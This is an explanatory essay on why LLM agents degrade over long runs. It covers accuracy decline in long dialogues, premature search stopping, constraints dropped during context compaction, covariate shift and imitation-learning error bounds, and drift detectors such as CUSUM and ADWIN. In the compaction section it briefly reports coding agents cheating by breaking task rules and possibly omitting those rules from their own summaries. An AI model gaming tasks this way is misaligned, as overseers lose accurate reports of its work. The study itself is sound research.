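Şenol's other experiment resembles the ledger agent's work more closely. In each 100-turn dialogue, the user reports events such as deliveries and transfers and asks one question per turn about the resulting budget, stock, laboratory volumes or project dates. A program computes the right answer. Şenol first measured how well each model answered isolated questions at 12 levels of difficulty, then chose levels that suited that model. Some dialogues got harder partway through on a fixed schedule, and others stayed at the same difficulty.

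Each model completed 30 dialogues in two conditions. It received either the full history or only the latest message and an exact summary of the current state that a program computed.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
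| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Over all 100 turns, the summary raised accuracy by 0.52 to 0.59, depending on the model. In dialogues where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary. The summary serves as a fresh-context control, so the high accuracy with it shows that the late questions were not themselves too hard.

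This does not explain why the full history did so badly because, as Şenol acknowledges, the summary removes the earlier replies, shortens the context and corrects any mistakes all at once. Carried-over mistakes could account for much of the collapse. If 85% of updates were correct and no mistakes were repaired, only 10% of balances would be right by turn 14 (0.85¹⁴). The real models did not have to build on their earlier balances, since the original events were still in the context. Even so, the result is better evidence for keeping the state outside the transcript than for a fall in the reliability of each step.

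A comparison within dialogues found that, at the same level of difficulty, accuracy was 0.118 lower in turns 51 to 100 than in turns 1 to 50. This also understates the total loss, because most of the fall had happened by turn 20.

### Searches that stop too early

An agent can also fail by stopping too early. Xia and colleagues gave four large open-weight models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5) questions that required long searches, on the live web or in a fixed collection of documents. As searches got longer, the models increasingly gave up or offered an answer they described as unconfirmed, long before their context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens were full. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's searches and 53.4% of Qwen3.5's ended with the model giving up or offering a wrong, unconfirmed answer.

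Harder questions tend to require longer searches, so lower accuracy in long searches is weak evidence of decline. Xia and colleagues therefore ran every question five times. Even on questions that a model usually answered correctly, it had evidently often stopped too soon in the runs that failed.

The researchers suspected that failed attempts in the context were responsible. A second model labelled each step by whether the agent was struggling, meaning it was making no progress or repeating failed attempts. Among GLM-4.7's searches of similar length, those with more struggling generally ended inconclusively more often. Longer searches also ended inconclusively more often than shorter ones with a similar share of struggling. The link between struggling and inconclusive endings is only a correlation, since a hard question could cause both.

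The interventions are more informative. Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching when it was about to stop, up to twice per run, reduced its inconclusive failures only from 58.2% to 57.8%. Shortening the history had a much larger effect. When Qwen3.5 summarised its context every time it reached 32,000 tokens, inconclusive failures on BrowseComp fell from 53.4% to 2.4%, and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 46.6%. The agent also searched for longer, making 57.7 tool calls per question instead of 21.7, but 38.0% of its runs now ended without any answer.

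Raising the limit showed the same pattern. With summaries at 64,000 tokens, inconclusive failures rose to 20.2%, but accuracy was still 45.0%. The length of the history therefore affected when the agent gave up much more than whether it found the answer.

A more direct test is to give agents the same task after a short history and after a long one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes such a study of web agents. Their success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% with the longer history, although the context still contained the information they needed. The agents mostly lost track of the original goal or repeated the same actions.

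### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction shortens an agent's history by summarizing it, but the summary can leave out something important. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines what is lost. In one of its tasks, an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The prompt tells the agent not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. These rules appear only once, so the agent keeps them after compaction only if the summary repeats them.

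On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each summary draws on the one before, so a rule that has dropped out doesn't return. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints.

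Some agents did break the rules, but they began cheating before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't explain why they started. The researchers note that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to write it down.

They also took 44 real sessions between users and coding agents and checked 269 constraints that the users had stated before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer what it is building from its files, but an instruction such as Yue's to wait before deleting mail may exist only in the conversation.

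*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports much heavier losses. In its tests, which combined constraints written by real users with runs of coding agents, summaries kept at most 28.6% of the constraints. Part of the gap arises because the study counted only side constraints, which govern how a task should proceed, and not requirements for the product itself. Salle and colleagues add that the study tested mostly open-weight models with smaller context windows.

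Neither figure measures how often a lost instruction ruins a run. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) has a design that could measure this, at least for task completion. It takes successful runs, compacts the context partway through and has the agent continue from there. Some runs would fail the second time by chance, even without compaction, so also continuing from the uncompacted context would be a useful control.

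### Why Mittal found that a shorter context made things worse

Mittal found that agents declined faster with a shortened history, the opposite of what Şenol and Xia and colleagues found. Mittal tested nine models, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3. In three kinds of task, the agent received up to 32 instructions to update several account balances, follow a variable through a series of assignments, or edit a short string. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each link.

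In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal concludes that the hazard rises during a run. But the first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it, so mistakes carried forward could produce the same fall without a rising hazard.

The hidden chain provides better evidence because every link requires the same kind of step. If an agent's reliability is constant, its success rate on 16 links should be the square of its success rate on eight.

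| Model | Success at 8 links | Expected at 16 if reliability is constant | Measured at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

All three did worse than expected. A mixture of easy and hard chains can't explain this, because it would raise the measured rate above the expected one. However, the measured rates seem to come from only about 15 runs each, and some are strange. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 7% of runs with four links and 33% with 16, so something other than length must have affected the results.

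For the other three kinds of task, Mittal compared three ways of supplying the same operations. In the natural condition, the agent received one operation per turn and kept the full history. In the compressed condition, it kept only a carried-forward state and the most recent history. In the padded condition, it received all the operations in one message. Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by 0.64 in the natural condition, 0.50 in the compressed one and 0.67 in the padded one.

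The padded condition declined at about the natural rate but started lower. The lower start seems to contradict Laban and colleagues, who found that models do better when they get a task all at once. The findings may differ because an agent that receives one operation at a time writes down intermediate results. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering directly, including DeepSeek-V3, could chain no more than about six additions in one reply.

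From the compressed condition Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and the length of the context doesn't. This goes too far, because compression changed the information available as well as its length. What replaced the history differed from study to study:

| Study | What the model received instead of the full history | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Şenol | The exact current state, computed by a program | Accuracy 0.52 to 0.59 higher |
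| Sinha and colleagues | The most recent turns, including the latest total | Good performance lasted for more turns |
| Xia and colleagues | A model-written summary, recent tool results, or reports from sub-agents | Usually higher accuracy, with many more searches |
| Mittal | A carried-forward state and the recent history | Faster decline |

Şenol's summary included everything the model needed and corrected its mistakes. A web search agent that loses a page can look it up again, but Mittal's agents could not recover an operation once it had left the context. If a balance they had carried forward was wrong, they no longer had the evidence to correct it.

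The sliding window that Sinha and colleagues used is harder to reconcile with Mittal's result, because it also kept only recent turns. But their task depends on a single number that appears in every reply, whereas Mittal's agents tracked several accounts, or a variable that might not have come up for many turns. Mittal also doesn't make clear whether the agent or a program wrote the carried-forward state, which matters a great deal, as Serval's corrupted counter shows.

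Even a good summary can do harm if it comes at the wrong time. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-4B summarise its work on olympiad mathematics problems at fixed intervals. After a summary, its answer changed from wrong to correct 1,486 times and from correct to wrong 1,009 times. Overall, the fixed summaries raised accuracy from 38.9% to 41.4%. Skipping every summary that came when the answer was already right would have raised accuracy to 52.9%, but that requires the correct answers, which a deployed system doesn't have. Letting the model choose when to summarise, using a short checklist, achieved 45.5%.

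*LEAD* (2026) compares truncating the context with splitting the work into isolated steps, and finds that isolation accounts for most of the improvement in long tasks. So Mittal is right to warn against simply cutting off old context, though the experiment doesn't rule out context length as a cause of the decline.

### Divergence that levels off

Some measures don't keep getting worse during an episode. Dongre and colleagues studied three small or mid-sized models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B) over conversations of about eight to ten turns. In one task, the model had to keep its text formal while the user increasingly asked for a casual style. In another, it played a customer with a particular goal. At each turn, they compared the model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1 using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions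 are identical and grows as they differ more.

The divergence did not keep growing but fluctuated around a level that differed between models. Dongre and colleagues describe this with a simple equation for the divergence D at turn t:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic change, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. To estimate g, they fitted a straight line, g(D) = a + b·D. If b is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and D settles where the expected change is zero, at −a/b. For example, with a = 10.2 and b = −0.5, a divergence of 10 would rise to 15.2, then 17.8, then 19.1, and level off at 20.4.

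That was the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B. Reminders of the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it to 17.6. They also raised the scores another model gave the replies by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

The fitted line is weak evidence that anything pulls the model back, because in a series of only eight to ten values, b tends to be negative even for a random walk. The conversations are also too short to rule out later decline. Serval's model, for example, made most of its errors with duplicates after step 200.

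More importantly, the divergence measures how much a model differs from GPT-4.1, not how often it is wrong. A model's performance can also level off when it is already very poor. In Şenol's dialogues, accuracy stopped falling after about 20 turns because it had reached 0.1.

Reminders don't always help either. When Serval repeated the full rules before every step, the model made an error with duplicates within 25 steps in all eight runs. The short reminder that worked contained only the exact value the model had lost.

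### How far the decline persists in stronger models

Most of these experiments used small or already old models. Şenol chose models partly because they made enough mistakes to measure. A stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, did too well on isolated questions even at the hardest levels, so testing the best models would require harder questions.

Newer models are likely to decline less. Large models handled 100 turns of error-free history almost perfectly in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, and reasoning removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. When the researchers asked reasoning models to add as many numbers as possible in one reply, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. However, this test measures endurance within one reply, and an agent that takes 2,000 separate steps also has to cope with tool results and its own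 earlier replies.

Results from long software and research tasks are also encouraging. Salle and colleagues forced agents to compact at different context sizes, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, and GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.38 at reproducing research papers when it compacted at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. All these tasks are less demanding than a long conversation whose details exist only in the transcript, because the agent could reread its files after a compaction.

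*You don't need long context* (2026) limits the context much more tightly, to as little as 16,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GPT 5.6 Sol matched or beat its baseline score at every limit. Claude Opus 4.5 beat its baseline at every limit except the tightest, where it scored 1.2 percentage points lower. The largest gains were 4.4 points for GPT 5.6 Sol and 4.8 for Claude Opus 4.5. If a long history seriously harmed these models on such tasks, removing most of it should have helped more, unless the summaries did nearly as much harm.

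The loss of instructions has clearly persisted, since even Claude Opus 4.6 omitted one of the three rules in about half of its summaries. It is harder to judge whether individual steps still become less reliable, because these results are scores for whole tasks. A coding agent could make more mistakes late in a run without lowering its score, as long as it fixed them all before the final tests.

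## Is within-episode degradation a kind of covariate shift?

When more of the ledger agent's invoices come from abroad, its inputs change, the rules stay the same and its error rate rises. A long transcript seems to have a similar effect. The input at step 200 looks very different from the input at step 1, the approval rule is the same, and the agent may make more mistakes. Several researchers therefore describe decline during a run as covariate shift. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

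1. The model's input is its whole context, not just the latest message.
2. Contexts at step 200 have a different distribution from contexts at step 1.
3. Long contexts full of the model's own output were rarer in its training.
4. Models do worse on inputs that were rare in training.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) make the clearest case for this view in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They point out that a software agent's reasoning and tool calls go back into the model at every later turn, so the shift can build up in the transcript as well as in the files the agent edits. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) applies the same reasoning to dialogue. A model that learned to reply to correct histories must later reply to histories it wrote itself, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias.

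### Rath's simulated agents

Rath lists "distributional shift" as one of three mechanisms behind agent drift, meaning that inputs move further from the training data as an interaction goes on. The other two are irrelevant old material that crowds the context, and feedback, in which one wordy reply makes another more likely. Rath also names three forms of drift: semantic drift, in which an agent departs from its original task; coordination drift, in which several agents stop working well together; and behavioral drift, in which an agent picks up unplanned habits. Rath's Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, such as the order of tool calls and how often a person has to step in, into a score between 0 and 1.

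Rath simulated 847 workflows, modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and generated the correctness labels too, so none of the paper's figures come from live runs. Task success was 87.3% in stable workflows and 50.6% in drifting ones, but this shows only what the simulation's assumptions imply. The comparison is also partly circular, because Rath sorted the workflows by an index that includes the rate of human intervention, then reported that the low-scoring ones needed about three times as much intervention.

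Rath uses distributional shift to explain why simulated finance agents drifted more often than office-automation agents, citing the specialised language of finance. But that language is just as specialised at step 1 as at step 500, so it can't explain why an agent gets worse in between. Elsewhere in the paper, Rath attributes the same gap to ambiguous tasks. As remedies, Rath proposes summarising the history, avoiding or resetting unstable agents, and adding examples from early in the run, none of which involves retraining the model.

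### What holds by definition

The model receives its whole context at every step, and contexts change as a run proceeds. Let Pₖ(c) be the distribution of contexts at step k. Without compaction, P₁ and P₂₀₀ don't overlap for the ledger agent, because every context at step 200 contains 199 earlier invoices and no context at step 1 contains any. Since the correct output for a given complete context stays the same, the difference between step 1 and step 200 meets the definition of covariate shift.

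This depends on treating the whole context as X. If X is only the latest invoice, the mix of invoices may stay constant all month, in which case there is no covariate shift. But the correct remaining balance after a €1,800 invoice changes as the agent spends the budget, so an ordinary month would count as concept drift.

If X is instead the whole context, every run longer than one step involves covariate shift, including runs in which the agent gets no worse. Covariate shift alone therefore can't explain a decline. The explanation has to come from the claims that long contexts are rare in training and that this rarity causes the mistakes.

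### Are long runs still rare in training?

Lauffer and colleagues measured how far an agent's contexts move from those it trained on. Their two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had learned to fix software bugs by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They generated 50 runs per model on ten problems, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and compared the imitators' vectors with Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, and rose more slowly after that.

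The estimate is rough because the researchers fitted a distribution in 4,096 dimensions to only ten histories at a time. But samples of Claude's own runs stayed close to one another on the same measure, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The measurement doesn't show whether the imitators' decisions got worse as the distance grew.

Dongre and colleagues measured a divergence that leveled off, but this distance might not. They compared two models on the same history, whereas Lauffer and colleagues compared the histories themselves.

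A model that learns by imitation sees mostly another model's runs. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own runs and training favours the actions that led to success, so it trains on contexts full of its own output. These runs have become very long. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trains agents on runs that last for hours and process nearly a million tokens, counting text again each time the harness resends it. Alibaba trained Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 700,000 tokens per run. Its score on a test of building whole code repositories rose from 52.5% to 58.5% in 48 training steps. The training runs use harnesses that companies also use in deployment, including compaction.

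Other developers also train models for long tasks. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents with contexts of 128,000 tokens and more than 75 rounds of tool use. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes that model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows".

We can no longer assume that long contexts are rare in training, though they may still be rare for a particular job. A model trained on thousands of long programming runs may never have been trained on a month of invoices, and developers disclose too little about their training data for a customer to check. If agents get worse during an episode because long contexts are rare in training, then training on long runs should reduce the decline most on the kinds of work those runs cover. Higher scores on whole tasks don't test this prediction, because they don't compare early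 steps with late ones.

### Mistakes that rarity does not explain

The best evidence that models degrade because long histories are rare in training is that smaller models in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues did worse at turn 100 even when every earlier reply was correct. But long texts may be harder to use however many a model has seen. Separating the two explanations would require training a model on long, error-free histories and checking whether the decline disappears.

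The extra mistakes that followed planted errors in the same experiment are harder to explain by rarity. The researchers relate them to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. A model that continues a list of wrong totals with another wrong total may be successfully applying what it learned in training. Larger models, which are generally better at predicting text, were just as prone to these extra mistakes.

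Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report an even more awkward case in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations in which users had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a set of 264 conversations, they also tried repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 with the repeated word, so a shorter context can't explain the improvement.

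Transcripts in which the assistant writes "Acknowledged" fifty times in a row did not lower scores, even though they are surely rarer in training than ordinary conversations. The content of the earlier replies evidently mattered more than how familiar the transcript looked.

The effect was also uneven. The researchers took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them, but at most positions the replacement made no difference. The 63.7% is probably somewhat inflated, since each conversation had about six chances to improve and the researchers had selected conversations with poor results.

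An agent can fail at a late step even when its input is ordinary. If the ledger agent's balance has been wrong since step 40, it needs the old invoices to correct it, and more training on long transcripts wouldn't help. If compaction has dropped an instruction, the next context may be short and ordinary, so the covariate-shift account would predict good performance. Mittal found poor performance when agents lost part of their history. *AgentLongBench* (2026) likewise concludes that context length alone doesn't explain its agents' failures. The agents struggled to track facts that changed over many steps, and did worse when the answer was in dense tool logs, even at the same total length.

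### A shift that the agent produces itself

Foreign invoices arrive regardless of what the ledger agent does, but much of the text in a long transcript comes from the agent itself. Two copies of the agent could receive the same 199 invoices and still have different contexts at step 200 because one made a posting error at step 40.

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert, analysed this kind of shift well before language-model agents existed. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that ordinary training guarantees fail when a system's decisions influence its later inputs. One of their tests was a racing game. If the program steers slightly off the track, it sees views that are missing from the expert's recordings, because the expert stayed on the track. It has no examples of how to get back, so it may steer further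 off.

Let T be the number of steps and ε the chance of a mistake in the situations that the expert encounters. Let J(π) be the expected total cost when the trained system π acts, and J(π\*) the cost when the expert acts, with each step costing at most 1. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

The square appears because one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the system gets everything wrong after its first mistake. It then averages 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of mistakes. If each mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. This differs from compounding with constant reliability because the later decisions become worse.

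The bound describes the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some tasks reach quadratic growth, but they also developed a training method that often avoids it. The method, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and adds those answers to the training data. If the error rate in the learner's own situations is ε, the bound becomes

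J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

Here u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. For the ledger agent, a wrong balance is easy to correct while the invoices are available, but a payment to a fraudulent supplier may be hard to recover.

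### The same decline every month

Covariate shift is usually pictured with a "before" and an "after". Suppose instead that the ledger agent's error rate rises steadily from 1% at the first invoice to 5% at the 400th, and that this happens every month. The agent then averages about 12 errors a month, with 1.5 among the first hundred invoices and 4.5 among the last hundred. A chart of monthly errors would be flat apart from random variation.

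The inputs would look stable too. Over a month of n steps, the distribution of all the contexts that the model receives is

P̄(c) = (1/n) · Σₖ Pₖ(c)

If the invoices, the rule and the deployed system don't change, P̄ is the same in January and June. The distribution over whole episodes stays constant, while accuracy falls within each episode. There is a shift between early and late steps, and perhaps between training and deployment, but not from month to month.

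Şenol found a decline of this kind even in the 100-turn dialogues whose questions stayed easy. Among questions of equal difficulty, accuracy was 0.185 lower in the second half of these dialogues than in the first.

| | More foreign invoices | A longer transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the new inputs | Suppliers | The agent's replies, along with new invoices and tool results |
| When the shift happens | When purchasing changes | In every episode |
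| Effect of a restart | None | Returns the context to its starting state |
| Comparison of one month with the next | Shows a change | Can show no change |

The effect of a restart matters most in practice. An engineer who hears "covariate shift" may well collect examples of the new inputs and retrain the model. That is a reasonable response to foreign invoices, but when the problem is a long transcript, a restart may fix it and cost less than retraining.

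### When retraining is the right remedy

Covariate shift explains a decline well when the context contains everything the agent needs and no misleading errors, but the agent still fails because it was trained on too few such contexts. Retraining can help in these cases. Lauffer and colleagues started runs with a weaker model, switched to Claude partway through, and trained the weaker model on Claude's part. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 961 of these mixed runs and 2,000 ordinary expert runs solved 40.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.0% when trained on 3,000 expert runs alone.

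A DAgger-style method also did well in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), beating the best alternative by 3.9 percentage points with a 4-billion-parameter model. But that alternative already trained on the model's own runs, so the gain doesn't measure the benefit of familiar contexts. Both studies scored whole tasks, so we can't tell whether late steps improved more than early ones.

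Training an agent on more of its own contexts isn't enough by itself. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the larger model on its own steps in the mixed runs, it solved only 31.8% of the problems, up from 31.2% before this training. All the training runs had ended in success, but they still contained poor steps for the model to learn from. Fine-tuning the ledger agent on its own late transcripts could also train it on poor steps.

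Retraining is also a poor response to missing information. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because the requested summary length did not match the context budget, so the harness kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Training continued to produce rewards, but it risked teaching the model to cope with a memory failure that a corrected setting would have prevented. Penalising long runs would not have restored the missing history.

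For work like the ledger agent's, a reset with an accurate record of the current state is usually the better first remedy. In Şenol's dialogues, such a record restored most of the lost accuracy without retraining, and cut the prompt at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The record has to include the standing instructions and everything else that later steps depend on. A reset without this record would remove the agent's old mistakes, but also the invoices it needs to recognise a duplicate.

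Some tasks can't be reduced to a short record. An agent that looks for patterns of fraud across 400 invoices may need to compare their full text, and it can't know in advance which details will matter. If it fails even with accurate copies of all the invoices in its context, resetting the context only removes the evidence, and training on long contexts is a more promising remedy.

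## How stream-learning drift detectors work

A company has to notice that the ledger agent has got worse before it can choose between resetting and retraining it. Drift detectors are one candidate for automating this. They monitor a series of observations and raise an alarm when its distribution seems to have changed. Most come from *stream learning*, the branch of machine learning for data that arrive one item at a time, such as card payments or electricity prices. A stream learner predicts the answer for each item, usually receives the correct answer later, and uses it to update itself. After an alarm, it can discard the examples from before the change and learn from newer ones.

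### The detection problem

Suppose the observations x₁, x₂, x₃, … follow a baseline distribution F₀ before observation ν and a different distribution F₁ from ν onwards, where ν is unknown. The baseline usually comes from a *reference period*, a stretch of data that the detector treats as normal. After each observation, a *stopping rule* determines from the data so far whether to raise an alarm. Let N be the index of the observation that triggers the alarm.

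The *average run length* is the expected value of N when no change ever happens, so a long average run length means few false alarms. The *detection delay* is N − ν, the number of observations between the change and the alarm. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, combines the two in one problem:

minimise E(N − ν | N ≥ ν), subject to E(N | no change) ≥ B

Here B is the shortest average run length the user will accept. A stricter alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the true ones. The delay also depends on what happened just before the change, since a run of unusually good results can leave a detector further from its threshold. Researchers therefore often compare detectors by their average delay after the least favourable history, a method that goes back to *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971).

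A detector with an average run length of 1,000 can raise a false alarm before the 1,000th observation. If false alarms arrive at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a month of 400 invoices is about 33%.

### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

Page proposed the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, for quality control in 1954. It gives each observation a score, the logarithm of how much more likely that observation is after the change than before it:

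sᵢ = ln(p₁(xᵢ) / p₀(xᵢ))

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities under F₀ and F₁. As Basseville and Nikiforov (1993), in *Change Detection Algorithms*, explain, the average score is negative before the change and positive after it. CUSUM adds up the scores, never letting the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total g reaches a threshold h:

gᵢ = max(0, gᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ), with an alarm when gᵢ ≥ h

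Suppose an agent's chance of getting a step right falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and someone marks every step as a success or a failure.

| Outcome | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 0.7 | ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 |
| Failure | 0.1 | 0.3 | ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 |

Before the change, the average score is 0.1 × 1.10 − 0.9 × 0.25, or about −0.12, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the change, it is 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.154 with unrounded scores, so the total climbs.

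Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo show in *E-detectors* (2022) that a threshold of ln(B) guarantees an average run length of at least B. For B = 1,000 the threshold is 6.9, which the total reaches in about 45 steps at 0.154 per step. The classical formula for the shortest achievable delay when B is large, ln(B) divided by the average score after the change, gives the same figure. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 15 steps to the delay.

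The guarantee is conservative, since the true average run length at this threshold is roughly 14,000 steps. Someone who knew both success rates could simulate the stream and lower the threshold to about 4.2, which would bring the average run length near 1,000 and cut the delay to about 25 steps.

CUSUM is the best rule by the worst-case measure if F₀ and F₁ are both known, but users rarely know how bad a future change will be. If success falls only to 0.8, the same detector gains 0.019 per step on average and needs roughly 150 steps to raise an alarm.

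The relative weight of successes and failures matters too. In the example, one failure cancels more than four successes. A counter that adds 1 for a failure and subtracts 1 for a success would still fall by 0.4 per step on average after the change. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, found this flaw in the vote counts that some agents use to decide whether to keep trusting a stored memory. Equal weights are right only if the memory becomes as unreliable as it used to be reliable, for instance by going from 95% right to 95% wrong.

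Their work also illustrates why the total should not fall below zero. In one test, a change in the facts reduced a stored answer's reliability from 1.00 to 0.37. A CUSUM with suitable weights raised an alarm at the fourth checked answer, and the memory gave 29 outdated answers in all. Two counters without a floor had fallen so far below zero while the memory was good that it stayed in use until the end of the test and gave 2,427 outdated answers.

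The *Page-Hinkley test* is a close relative that many stream-learning programs include. Let xⱼ be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, x̄ⱼ the average up to that point, and a a small tolerance. The test keeps the sum

mᵢ = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ − a), for j from 1 to i

and raises an alarm when mᵢ exceeds its own lowest value so far by more than a threshold λ. CUSUM can take this form as well, since Basseville and Nikiforov show that resetting a sum at zero is equivalent to measuring its height above its running minimum. In the example, each CUSUM score equals 1.35 × (x − 0.186). A Page-Hinkley test with a fixed baseline of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.086 and a threshold of 5.1 would therefore raise exactly the same alarms.

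In practice, Page-Hinkley uses the running average as its baseline, so nobody has to specify the success rates, but the average gradually moves toward the new rate after a change. After 100 steps with 10% failures and 45 with 30%, the running average failure rate is 16%. Each new step then adds about 0.05 to the sum, compared with 0.11 just after the change.

### DDM

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, comes from Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*. It tracks a model's error rate pᵢ over the first i examples, along with the standard deviation of that rate:

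sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i)

A learner's error rate should fall or level off while the data distribution stays the same, so a clear rise suggests a change. DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the point where pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. It issues a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2·s_min and signals drift when pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3·s_min. The learner then retrains from scratch on only the examples that arrived since the warning.

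For an agent with a steady 10% error rate, the standard deviation after 100 steps is 0.03, so DDM signals drift when the error rate plus its standard deviation reaches 0.19. If the error rate then jumps to 30%, the alarm comes after about 40 more steps. If the jump comes after 1,000 steps instead, the alarm takes about 100 more. The longer history makes the baseline estimate more precise, but it also slows detection because the average includes so many old successes.

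DDM's two alarm levels correspond to 95% and 99% confidence for a single comparison. But DDM makes a new comparison at every step, always against the lowest error level so far, which may be low partly by chance. The confidence levels therefore don't translate into an average run length.

Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial data sets and on prices from an Australian electricity market. On one artificial set, it reduced a neural network's final error rate from 0.351 to 0.002. A simpler learner gained little from DDM on most of the artificial sets and did slightly worse on three. On the electricity data, predictions for the last day had an error rate of 0.104, as good as with the best of over a hundred training periods the researchers tried. DDM also raised no false alarms on census data from a single date, which is reassuring but thin evidence because it comes from one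 data set.

### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed ADWIN so that users would not have to guess how quickly their data would change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent observations, divides it into an older and a newer part at many possible points, and compares the averages of the two parts. If the averages differ by too much, ADWIN drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change.

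"Too much" comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. For parts with n₀ and n₁ observations, the averages must differ by at least

ε = √( ln(4/δ′) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and δ′ = δ / (n₀ + n₁)

The confidence parameter δ caps the probability of a false alarm at any one step. The detector divides δ by the window's length to account for the many places where the window can be split.

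With two parts of 50 observations and δ = 0.05, m is 25 and δ′ is 0.0005. Then ln(4/0.0005) is 8.99, and ε = √(8.99/50), or about 0.42. If the agent got 90% of the first 50 steps right, its accuracy over the next 50 would have to fall to about 48% to cause an alarm, so a fall to 70% would go undetected.

ADWIN can detect smaller changes when its window is longer. After 1,000 steps at 90%, it needs about 170 steps at 70% to detect the drop. With only 100 earlier steps, a difference of 0.2 never reaches the detection bound, however long the bad period lasts, because 100 observations give too imprecise an estimate of the old average.

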